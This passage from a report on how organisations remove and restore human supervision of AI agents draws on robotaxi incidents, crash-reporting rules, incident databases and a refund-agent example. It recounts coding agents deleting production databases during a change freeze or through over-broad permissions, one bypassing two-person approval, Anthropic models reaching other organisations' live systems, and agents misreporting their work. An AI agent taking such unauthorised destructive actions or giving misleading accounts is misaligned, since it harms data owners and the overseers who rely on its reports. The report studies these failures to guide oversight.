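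The event may also affect the people on call. The power cut in San Francisco reached Waymo's facilities and occupied firefighters who might otherwise have moved its cars. Waymo spreads its assistants over two US states and two cities in the Philippines, so a local failure shouldn't disconnect all of them, but they could still receive more questions than they can handle.

Few companies could afford to keep 220 people idle in case of a surge. They can plan to reduce the other numbers in the formula instead:

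- **Fewer agents at work.** Zoox, another robotaxi company, makes fewer cars available when its remote staff are overloaded.
- **Fewer requests per agent.** Waymo's blackout marking is an example, because cars that already know about the power cut have less to ask.
- **Less time per request.** One person can answer a question for many agents at once. At the retailer, a manager could decide to accept the courier's delivery email as proof for the rest of the week, which might settle 400 claims.

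Giving one answer to a group of 400 cases is efficient, but a wrong answer affects all 400. It also requires software that recognises when cases are connected. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis in the blackout were blocking others. Staff might have needed to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

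### The handover

Even when enough people are on call, an agent can get a bad answer because the person answering has only just been brought in. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on one such case. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out while it picked up children. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

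Senator Markey's office wondered whether the assistant lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated images. The licence concern applies mainly to Waymo's staff in the Philippines, and this assistant was in Michigan. The median delay from Waymo's US centres is about 150 milliseconds, which is unlikely to matter when a bus is standing still. Investigators haven't yet determined the cause. The office has stronger evidence for doubting the companies' assurance that their software would ignore dangerous advice, because this car had stopped correctly and then moved off after the assistant's one-word answer.

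The question was also risky because a mistaken "no" could have killed a child, while a mistaken "yes" would have held up an empty car for a minute. For questions like this, a company could require two assistants to agree before the car moves.

A good handover for a doubtful refund would include:

- the decision the clerk has to make, and by when
- why the agent stopped
- what it has already done, and whether anyone can reverse it
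- the evidence itself, such as the customer's photograph, with the agent's guesses marked as guesses
- the available options and what each would lead to
- what will happen if nobody answers.

The clerk should see the evidence before the agent's recommendation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns that agents can give misleading accounts of what they did, and that even an explanation can anchor a person to the agent's view. At Zoox, remote staff can see and hear what the car does, and can also see what it plans to do next.

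More context takes longer to read, though. If it doubles the time per request from three minutes to six, the requests in the staffing example keep 50 people busy instead of 25. For routine questions, a short first screen with the full record available if needed is a reasonable compromise.

### What the agent does while it waits

An agent needs a safe way to wait, because the person on call may answer late or not at all. If nobody responds to one of Aurora's self-driving trucks, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway, according to Interiano (2026) in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. The refund agent can hold the payment and tell the customer when to expect a decision.

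For other tasks, stopping is itself harmful:

| Task | What stopping can do | A safer rule |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing at a dark traffic light | Block an ambulance | Cross as at a four-way stop when the way is clear, or park out of the traffic |
| Renewing a prescription | Leave a patient without a drug they need | Ask while the patient still has tablets left, and send urgent cases straight to a doctor |
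| Updating a database | Leave half the records changed | Return to the last complete version |
| Preparing a court filing | Miss the deadline | Ask days ahead, and alert a second lawyer if the first doesn't reply |

In each case, somebody has to choose the fallback before the agent starts work. Silence should never count as approval of the action the agent asked about. If a task can't be interrupted safely, the agent should ask before beginning it.

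When the answer arrives, the agent should check that it still applies. Waymo describes a car that waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The refund agent should likewise check whether another clerk has already paid the customer.

### Bainbridge's argument

A good handover gives people the facts of a case, but they still need the skill to judge it. Like London's safety drivers, on-call staff lose the routine work that would keep them in practice, a problem Bainbridge described in *Ironies of Automation*.

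Once routine supervision ends, people on call can lose awareness of the current situation within minutes. They also lose skill, though much more slowly. A good handover can partly restore their awareness, but it can't restore their skill.

A 2025 study of colonoscopies provides some evidence of skill loss among professionals. In examinations done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time before they began using AI routinely and 22.4% of the time afterwards, Bangor University reports. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop. The doctors were still doing every examination themselves. Someone who takes only escalated cases gets less practice, so their skill might decline more, but the study didn't test this.

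### How agent design can weaken its overseers

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and add a step. An agent produces more plans, actions and explanations than its user can follow, so the user starts relying on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent summary. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate agents. If they count a tired user's approval as success, the next version may produce even more confident summaries and plans that are easier to skim, which would give its users less reason to look closely.

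This loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility. Much of their evidence about individual steps comes from people's own reports or from studies of chatbots. They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that search engine users have to evaluate a page, whereas agent users have to authorise actions while a long plan is under way. The second task is harder, but that doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

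### Keeping people ready

Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies without testing them, and the evidence for each varies.

The most direct way to address the problem Bainbridge described is to have on-call staff regularly work without the agent. If the retailer handles 1,000 refunds a week, it could give each on-call clerk 20 ordinary ones to decide alone. This would also show whether the clerks' error rate was rising. The amount of practice needed is still a guess. Utah's pilot may avoid the problem if its reviewing doctors also see their own patients.

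The earlier research on overreliance gives better support to having people record their own decision before they see the agent's, but this takes longer and users may dislike it.

Planted errors can reveal that a clerk's judgement is getting worse. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving a clerk who misses one a break, a change of task or retraining. They also propose watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. This is a weaker signal, because experience may have made the clerk faster. They acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance.

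Breaks and rotation should help with tiredness, but the industry has no common standard. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while Tesla's typically do 7.5 hours of active work. Performance measures can matter too. Waymo judges its assistants on correctness and handling time, and judging them on time could encourage a hasty answer to a question like the one in Austin.

People on call also need to practise for surges. Waymo trains assistants on recordings of real events and makes them requalify every six months. San Francisco wants regulators to require more, including joint exercises with the city and emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet. A retailer could replay its busiest day at ten times the usual volume to see which claims the clerks get to first.

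These exercises assume that the person once had the skill. Aurora has retrained some of its former vehicle operators, who already knew how to drive a truck, as remote assistants. Later recruits may never have done the job. The retailer can prepare new clerks by having them handle refunds without the agent for a few months before they go on call.

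## What incident records show

Incident records cover failures that happened, including ones nobody foresaw, while exercises show only how staff cope with problems somebody has imagined. The records matter more as supervision ends, because the clerk makes fewer corrections for the retailer to count.

To guide a decision about supervision, a record needs:

- a definition of an incident, so that everyone counts the same events (a wrongly refused refund might count, or only an overpayment)
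- a duty to report, because people may otherwise leave out the embarrassing cases
- exposure, meaning the number of refunds, miles or actions in which an incident could have happened
- severity, so that 20 refunds that are $1 out don't outweigh one that is $5,000 out
- the supervision regime in force at the time, because it affects both how many errors reach customers and how many errors anyone finds.

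Exposure and supervision are the easiest details to leave out, and without them an incident count can give the wrong trend. Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 refunds in January and the retailer records 20 wrong ones. In June, the agent handles 10,000 and the retailer records 40. The count has doubled, but the recorded error rate has fallen from 2% to 0.4%.

| What the retailer calculates | January | June | Apparent change |
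|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds recorded | 20 | 40 | Twice as bad |
| Share of refunds handled | 2% (20 of 1,000) | 0.4% (40 of 10,000) | Five times as good |
| Share of refunds read, if the clerk read only 1,000 in June | 2% (20 of 1,000) | 4% (40 of 1,000) | Twice as bad |

If the clerk read every refund in both months and caught the same share of errors, the agent has become much more reliable. But if the retailer switched to a 10% sample in the spring, all 40 errors came from the 1,000 refunds the clerk read. In that case, the error rate has doubled, and about 360 more wrong refunds probably went out unnoticed. Anthropic's comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions has a similar gap, because it omits the total number of sessions they came from.

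The plain count is still useful for planning staffing. Even if the agent has improved, the retailer has 40 refunds to correct in June instead of 20.

### The US crash-reporting order

Incidents involving self-driving cars are much better documented than those involving most AI systems because the law requires it. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has ordered named manufacturers and operators to report crashes. *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, sets the current terms.

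The order defines a crash as any physical impact with a road user or property that causes or allegedly causes damage, injury or death. A car can be involved without touching anything, for example if its sudden braking contributes to a collision between two other cars. The company must report the crash if the automated system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact, so it can't leave out a crash just because the system handed control to a person a moment earlier.

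The deadline depends on how serious the crash was and what kind of system was driving:

| Deadline | Self-driving systems (SAE Levels 3 to 5) | Driver assistance (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | A death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, a tow-away, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other unprotected road user | The same, except tow-aways |
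| The 15th of the following month | Other crashes with over $1,000 of damage, or with less if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The order runs for three years from April 2025. NHTSA's May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), says the agency plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. The order currently covers 106 companies.

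The previous version of NHTSA's crash-reporting order gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes. According to the agency's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), this forced companies to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. NHTSA expects about 5,400 reports a year of crashes involving self-driving systems and 3,700 involving driver assistance. We can't tell from these totals which technology is safer, because the first includes minor crashes and neither comes with the number of miles driven.

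NHTSA deliberately leaves out mileage, and in May it rejected requests to collect mileage and near misses. The agency describes the order as an early-warning mechanism, not a way to make "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and it can still ask for mileage when it investigates. This suits investigators, who can decide whether to look into a crash from a prompt report, even an unverified one, without knowing the crash rate. The rate is necessary for deciding whether to remove a safety driver, and Waymo's crashes can be compared with those of human drivers only because Waymo publishes its mileage.

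A duty to report also works only if the company knows about the crash. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, cites two fatal crashes involving Ford's driver-assistance system, BlueCruise. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other from federal investigators after a month. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but hadn't designed the collection to detect crashes. Consumer Reports wants any company that can monitor its cars to be required to find and report crashes.

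NHTSA replied that its definition of "notice" already covers information from any source, including news reports and customer complaints. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because a company still has no duty to look for crashes. Better monitoring can therefore make a company look worse. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page warns that a manufacturer with advanced data collection may report more crashes than one that relies on customer reports.

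Reports identify the type of system engaged, which separates cars that a driver should have been watching from those designed to drive themselves. Companies have sometimes put crashes in the wrong group, and NHTSA is working with them to correct this. Companies can ask the agency to keep three things confidential: the software version, the account of what happened, and whether the car was inside its operating domain. The last would help anyone setting limits for an agent, because a crash outside the domain suggests that the company failed to enforce its limits, while a crash inside it may mean that the limits were too wide.

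### What exists for professional agents

No comparable order appears to exist for agents that write code, handle refunds or draft court filings. Most of what the public knows comes from press reports, which volunteers and researchers collect in databases. The two largest open ones are the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, which also covers controversies. When Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) copied both in June 2026 for *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, the AI Incident Database held 1,505 records and the AIAAIC repository held 2,249.

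The databases miss many incidents, even ones that become public. Wang and colleagues compared 16 incidents in the first database with 20 in the second, all with the word "agent" in their titles, and found only six in both. If being in one database made an incident no more or less likely to be in the other, that overlap would suggest about 53 such incidents in total (16 × 20 ÷ 6), of which the two databases together contain 30. The true total is probably higher, because both rely on the press and so tend to include the same well-publicised cases.

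Companies also disclose some incidents themselves. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes several from July and August, mostly involving models being tested. Anthropic, for example, reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems, one of which went undetected for months. Such disclosures can reveal failures that no journalist would have found, but they leave out anything the company didn't notice or chose not to publish.

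Legal duties to report AI incidents are narrower than the crash order. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) said that a European duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk and general-purpose AI was still to come and that California's reporting laws were emerging. It recommends extending the European duty to all types of incidents, with deadlines from 24 hours to 15 days depending on severity, and protecting companies that disclose near misses. Without that extension, a retailer that wrongly refuses thousands of $20 refunds might never have to report the errors.

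The crash order and the databases compare like this:

| What a record needs | US crash order | Public AI incident databases |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A physical impact above set thresholds | Harm or controversy that became public |
| Duty to report | Yes, for 106 companies | No |
| Exposure | No, unless NHTSA investigates | No |
| Severity | Yes | Usually, as the press described it |
| Supervision regime | Partly, through the type of system engaged | No |

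### Testing a press-based database against mandatory reports

Abraham and colleagues tested whether a large enough collection of news reports can show if a risk is rising or falling. They used self-driving cars, for which news reports can be checked against California's mandatory reports. Companies testing the cars there must report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year.

The researchers took 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering July 2014 to February 2025. The database had no incidents in 57% of those months. From 2019 onwards, when it could be compared with California's collision reports, it never had more than four incidents in a month, while California received up to 22 reports. The two monthly counts were only weakly correlated, at 0.12 on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for late press reports raised the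 correlation only to 0.20.

Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases borrowed from disease monitoring, such as "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion". The phases based on the database matched those based on the official reports in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The database showed no sign of three shifts in the official figures, in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023.

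Part of the mismatch probably comes from the definition. The 75 incidents included some with Tesla cars that a driver was supposed to be supervising, and a few from outside California, neither of which would appear in the state's reports. But a cleaner selection is unlikely to make the series reliable, because so many months have no recorded incidents. One of the researchers, Sean McGregor, introduced the database in 2021, so the team had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

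Miles driven strongly affected the numbers. Deployment grew roughly a hundredfold over the decade. In the four years with mileage data, monthly incidents stayed almost level while incidents per million miles fell. That would mean the cars were getting safer, but the fall was small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers argue that experts can still learn something from the database by combining it with what they know about the industry. They assume that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents mostly follows the number of miles driven. They then use the reports to work out when fleets grew or shrank, such as when Cruise arrived on California's roads in 2022 and withdrew after a crash in October 2023.

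The researchers acknowledge that this identifies changes in deployment, not in risk. A retailer can't make the same assumption, because it needs to know whether its agent has become worse, perhaps after a model update. The researchers also already knew the industry's history, so the exercise doesn't show that experts could have spotted the changes as they happened.

Press reports are likely to be an even poorer guide to professional agents. A car crash happens in public, and the police may come. A customer who doesn't get a $20 refund may not know that an agent made the decision, and no newspaper will report the case.

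### Twelve ways agents fail people

Incident reports can still show how things go wrong, though not how often. Wang and colleagues used the two databases to build a taxonomy of failures between agents and people. They searched for agent products, tags and words in titles, removed duplicates, and checked 950 candidates against news reports, which left 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026. Their definition of an agent is broader than this report's and includes chatbots and voice assistants.

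Two researchers described what had broken down in 200 of the incidents, grouped similar failures and revised the groups over more than 16 rounds. The result was 12 types of failure:

| When it happens | Types of failure |
|---|---|
| While the agent works | People don't know they are dealing with an AI or what its role is; they can't tell where information came from; they can't see what the agent is doing; they can't easily limit or redirect it; it goes beyond the task |
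| After something goes wrong | Nobody notices the error; nobody has time to stop it; an attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person fails; nobody can repair the damage |
| Over repeated use | The agent's behaviour drifts; its authority spreads to other tasks; people come to depend on it in unhealthy ways |

An incident could belong to several types. The most common type was going beyond the task (261 incidents), followed by unclear sources of information (224). In 152 incidents, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people.

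The researchers also graded each incident by the agent's autonomy. Autonomy was low if a person was involved in each of the agent's contributions, and high if the agent took the lead and the person only delegated, approved or observed. They graded 453 incidents as low-autonomy and 242 as high-autonomy. When the two researchers graded 139 incidents separately, they agreed almost perfectly on autonomy and well on the types of failure.

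All 12 types of incident occurred at both low and high autonomy, so highly autonomous agents needed no new category, but the incidents took different forms. In one type, people had no time to intervene. A low-autonomy example might be a false news alert that reached phones as soon as the software wrote it, and a high-autonomy example might be a deleted database. Of the 60 incidents of this type, 54 involved high autonomy.

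Wang and colleagues give several reasons for caution:

- Public records favour severe incidents, consumer products and English-language news, and rarely include failures that an organisation caught internally.
- The high-autonomy incidents are mostly recent, so some differences may reflect newer products or changes in what journalists cover.
- Most of the incidents used to develop the categories involved low autonomy. A collection with more autonomous agents might have produced different ones.
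- Two levels of autonomy are crude. A person who approves a plan beforehand and one who reads a summary afterwards both count as high autonomy, although only the first can stop a bad plan.

The search also missed incidents. The researchers checked 280 of the records they hadn't selected and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, they missed about 230 in all and found roughly three-quarters of the relevant ones. None of the 23 needed a new category, which is some reassurance that the categories are complete.

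The finding also depends on how broad the categories are. A type that covers both a sports result shown too early on a phone and the loss of a company's data can fit almost any incident. The 12 types are therefore a good checklist for a retailer planning tests, but weak evidence that more autonomous agents bring no new dangers.

Wang and colleagues conclude that lowering autonomy changes the form of a failure, not whether one happens, but their data don't establish this. Every type of failure did occur at low autonomy, though it may have occurred less often. Comparing the rates would require knowing how many tasks agents completed at each level, including those that went well. The 54 incidents out of 60 are consistent with some failures becoming more likely when nobody approves each step, but they can't establish that either without these task counts.

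### Three cases of deleted data and lost service

Three of the incidents involved professional work on live systems. All three had some form of supervision or control, which failed for a different reason in each case.

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company's production database during a freeze on all changes. The company's founder had ordered the freeze and repeated the instruction several times, but found out about the deletion only afterwards. The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete live data. Removing the agent's write access until the freeze ended would have enforced it. Wang and colleagues' account doesn't mention any later change.

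The second case happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. Amazon's Kiro agent was fixing a bug using an engineer's elevated access. Changes to production normally needed approval from two people, but the engineer's permissions let the agent bypass this. The agent deleted and recreated the environment, and a service in mainland China went offline for about 13 hours. AWS had had at least one similar disruption in the preceding months, but it tightened its review requirements only after this one.

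The agent worked with permissions that AWS had granted for the engineer's own job, so it was exempt from the two-person rule without anyone having decided that it should be. Singapore advises people not to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Following that advice wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent had only the engineer's authority. The agent needed its own login, with fewer permissions than the engineer's.

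In 2026, a coding agent from the software company Cursor was doing a routine task for a company called PocketOS in a staging environment, a copy of a system used for testing. It used an access token that someone had issued for managing internet domains, but the token also allowed changes to live data. The agent deleted the production database and all the backups stored with it in about nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to step in. The account of the incident records no later change, but a token with narrower permissions and a backup the agent couldn't reach would have limited the damage.

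The agent later wrote that it had broken every principle it was given. A log of the commands it ran and the permissions it used is better evidence of what happened than such a message.

None of the three organisations had tested a human check, met the criteria for removing it and then removed it. The cases are therefore evidence about enforcing limits, but provide little evidence about whether withdrawing supervision in careful stages is safe. They also can't show how common such deletions are, because nobody knows how many agents worked on live systems that year without deleting anything.

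A single case still shows that a kind of failure is possible, and other organisations can test whether it could happen to them. After reading about PocketOS, the retailer could check in an afternoon whether its refund agent's login can delete order records or backups.

### What a retailer should write down

Most of what the public databases leave out is easy to record at the time. Wang and colleagues list the autonomy level, the number of actions between the last human input and the harm, whether there was a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the result, and who bore the harm. For each wrong refund, the retailer could record:

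- the amount, and whether the retailer or the customer lost it
- the model version and the agent's permissions
- the supervision regime, and whether a person had seen the case
- how the error came to light, such as a sample, a complaint or a returned payment
- how long it took to discover, and whether anyone could reverse it
- what the retailer changed afterwards.

The retailer should also record each week how many refunds the agent handled and how many a person read, because nobody can reliably reconstruct those numbers after an incident. It should also record the errors that a clerk stops before payment. NHTSA had to weigh the burden of near-miss reports on 106 companies, but a retailer's clerk already sees these errors. If the clerk stops five payments to the wrong person in a month, the retailer learns about the fault before a customer loses any money.

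## When to restore supervision

Before the retailer stops having a clerk review refunds, it should decide what in its records would make it start again. This is harder to decide afterwards, because the clerk has other work, the savings are already in the budget, and a manager can excuse almost any single error.

### Conditions for going back

The retailer could set four conditions in advance:

| What happens | Example | First step |
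|---|---|---|
| A severe event | The agent pays $500 to the wrong person | Hold all payments until a clerk has read them |
| More errors in the samples | The clerk finds two in a monthly sample of 100 | Read 500 more recent refunds, and return to full review if six or more are wrong |
| A new model or new settings | The supplier replaces the model | Review the new version's refunds before release until it passes the first gate |
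| A change in the cases | Claims with photographs double in a month | Review the new kind of case before release |

The second condition includes an extra step because two errors in 100 could easily be bad luck. A clerk who recognises every error will find six or more in 500 refunds only about 4% of the time if the agent's error rate is still its usual 0.5%, but about 93% of the time if the rate has risen to 2%. At three minutes a refund, the extra reading takes 25 hours, which is much less work than restoring full review on a false alarm.

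Restoring supervision should take less evidence than removing it. A retailer might want 1,000 correct refunds from an AI agent before it removes a check, but one large payment to a stranger is enough reason to restore it. The drawback is that clerks who report errors create more work for themselves, so they may report fewer errors if the retailer doesn't set aside hours for that work.

Claude Code already has a simple condition of this kind, since it returns to manual approval after its automatic check blocks several actions.

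### Who decides, and how fast people can return

Any clerk should be able to pause the agent, because an unnecessary pause delays some refunds for an hour, while waiting for a slow manager to pause it could lead to much greater losses. Only the manager who agreed to remove the check should be able to restart the agent.

At Waymo, the Field Safety Committee can restrict where the cars drive, and the Safety Board decides on recalls. A restriction can take effect quickly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected the water, slowed down and kept going. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that Waymo filed with NHTSA, the company restricted its cars that same day when and where fast roads were more likely to flood. The Safety Board decided on a recall four days later, and in May Waymo was still working on the permanent fix.

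Waymo could act within hours because it only had to change its maps and weather rules. Bringing people back takes longer. If the retailer's agent handles 200 refunds a day, reading them all takes ten hours of clerks' time. An on-call clerk with four hours to spare each day can read 80, leaving 120 unread. After a five-day week, 600 customers would be waiting for an answer.

The retailer therefore needs to know which former clerks it can call back, whether their logins still work and how soon they can start. If they need two weeks, it should also decide beforehand which refunds to hold and which are small enough to risk getting wrong.

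### Cruise's crash and its reports

The best-known reversal in self-driving cars involved Cruise, which was owned mostly by General Motors. Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. By October 2023, the California DMV had already asked the company to halve its fleet while the agency investigated two crashes, according to Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023).

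On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The software misclassified the collision as a side impact and didn't detect that she was under the car. The car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. It would have done less harm by staying where it was, although pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions.

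Cruise's disclosure to regulators was a separate failure. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated it for Cruise and General Motors, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission. An engineer posted a message about the dragging on an internal channel at 3:45 a.m., and more than 100 employees knew of it before the company briefed officials later that day. Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, then wait for questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud.

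Cruise did send NHTSA the full video that day. But its written reports, one day and ten days after the crash, left out the dragging, although NHTSA required a description of what happened after the impact. Cruise had given a paralegal primary responsibility for those reports, with little oversight from its lawyers, while its executives concentrated on correcting news stories that blamed Cruise for the initial collision.

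Quinn Emanuel, which hadn't interviewed the regulators, said in January 2024 that the evidence so far didn't establish that anyone had meant to mislead them. That November, Cruise admitted a federal charge of providing a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. Under the agreement described in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California), the company paid a $500,000 fine and had to set up a safety compliance programme.

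The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on 24 October 2023. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives as grounds that the cars were unsafe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no end date. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so in effect the state moved it back to the first stage.

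Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", which suggests that full disclosure might have prevented it. But the firm wasn't asked to assess whether the cars were safe, and the DMV didn't say which ground for the suspension mattered more. Cruise never resumed its driverless service. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the suspension wasn't the only reason the service ended.

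The two failures need different repairs. Engineers can change how a car behaves after a collision and test the change. Better software wouldn't have corrected the reports. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a senior safety officer or engineer and a regulatory lawyer approve them. A retailer should treat an incomplete incident report as a reason in itself to restore supervision. If the people running the agent leave out part of what happened, nobody else can judge whether the agent is safe to leave unsupervised.

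### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began slowing or stopping for such buses and then driving on too soon.

The cause was a software update in August 2025 that gave Waymo's cars a new way of predicting what other road users would do. The cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it had not caused this problem before. After the update, the cars sometimes calculated that they were in a stopped school bus's way and moved off to clear it.

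NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), also filed by Waymo, gives the dates:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Most of the fleet receives the new software |
| 22 September | First known case, which Waymo finds through its own monitoring |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such cases and identify the cause |
| 30 October | The Field Safety Committee orders an urgent fix |
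| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
| 2 December | The Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

The recall mainly documented a repair Waymo had already made. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. It believed the fix made its cars better than human drivers at handling stopped buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

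School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded five more violations after Waymo told it, in a letter of 5 November, that the updates were in place. Installation took until 17 November, so some of those cars may not have had the fix yet, but that doesn't explain the later violations. In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars, and then recorded two or three more violations. By mid-January it had counted 24.

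On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, about three-quarters of the cars Waymo owns (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). NHTSA opened it because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). NHTSA hasn't yet found that the fix was inadequate.

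Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The lack of citations, if true, is encouraging at least for Austin, where all 519 of the district's buses have cameras that record passing cars. It is weaker evidence for places where a citation depends on somebody seeing the car. Schools were also closed for part of the period.

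The fix may have had some effect despite NHTSA's finding. The total number of incidents is confidential, and the period after the fix may be much longer than the period before it, so most incidents could have happened afterwards even if the monthly rate fell. But a successful fix should have brought the rate close to zero.

Some of the later incidents may have had another cause. In the January case in Austin, for example, the car stopped correctly and moved off only after a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. Even if Waymo had completely fixed the software fault, its cars could still have driven past school buses.

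### Testing the fix

A fix therefore needs its own test, separate from the evidence that justified removing supervision in the first place. Waymo did validate its update before installing it, but the filing doesn't describe how. If the refund agent had been paying the wrong customers, the retailer could test a repair like this:

1. Run the old version on saved cases until it makes the same mistake, to confirm the cause.
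2. Run the new version on those cases and on variations of them, such as customers with similar names or two orders on one day.
3. Have a clerk review the affected type of refund before release until there are enough clean cases.
4. Count every payment to the wrong customer, whatever caused it.

The third step can take a while. If the agent misdirected one refund in 200 before the repair, then by the rule of three it takes 600 cases with no errors found to show that the rate is now lower, or 1,000 if the clerk catches only 60% of errors. In the Austin car park, even 100 correct stops would not have ruled out a failure rate of 3%. A car park also has little of the traffic that surrounds a bus on a real street.

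The fourth step guards against fixing one cause and missing another, which also happened to Waymo on freeways. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned about and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction by driving between the cones. This time, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards or had failed to recognise the construction zone.

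The next day Waymo restricted freeway driving again until it could find and address the root causes. It began updating the software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June, more than five weeks after the second restriction.

### Restoring part of the supervision or all of it

Waymo kept its cars running on city streets during the freeway restriction, so most of the service could continue. But it refused when the Austin school district asked it to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law around school buses.

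Waymo had reason to adopt a smaller restriction than the one requested, such as avoiding streets with bus stops during the same hours. It did something similar for floods after only one incident, and the district had reported many violations involving children. The full request would have taken the cars off Austin's roads for about a third of each school day, including the busiest commuting hours, and no company can guarantee that it will never break a traffic law.

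A regulator that suspends a whole driverless service because of one fault may cause more injuries than it prevents. Waymo reports that its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. If human drivers took over the four million miles the fleet drove each week in early 2026, they would have about 12 more injury crashes a week. The real increase would probably be smaller, because many of Waymo's miles are empty and some passengers would take a bus or stay at home.

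Restoring review for only some claims works only if people know which claims the fault affects. If all the wrong refunds involved photographs, and 30 of the day's 200 claims include one, a clerk can review those 30 in an hour and a half instead of spending ten hours on all 200. But if the photographs are a coincidence, the fault can still affect the other 170 claims, which nobody is checking. The retailer should review every claim until someone confirms the cause, then narrow the review.

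A partial return to supervision also depends on honest information from whoever runs the agent. Because the DMV doubted Cruise's account of what its cars did, it couldn't have limited them to situations they handled safely. Full suspension was the more defensible choice, even though it also stopped rides that might have been safe.

Most professional agents can keep running when all the supervision is restored. The refund agent can still propose payments for a clerk to approve. This takes the clerk's time, but it lets the retailer build the record it needs to try removing supervision again. Cruise's remaining permit would similarly have allowed it to run its cars with safety drivers.

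### Whether businesses are going back

Some companies have restored human checks on agents after a failure. Amazon Web Services tightened its review requirements after its coding agent caused a 13-hour outage. This is good evidence about one company, but not about how common such reversals are.

Surveys by VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, seem to show a broader retreat from removing human review. VentureBeat asked organisations that use autonomous agents whether they let some changes to live systems go ahead without human review if they pass automated tests. The share that already did so or were building towards it within a year fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

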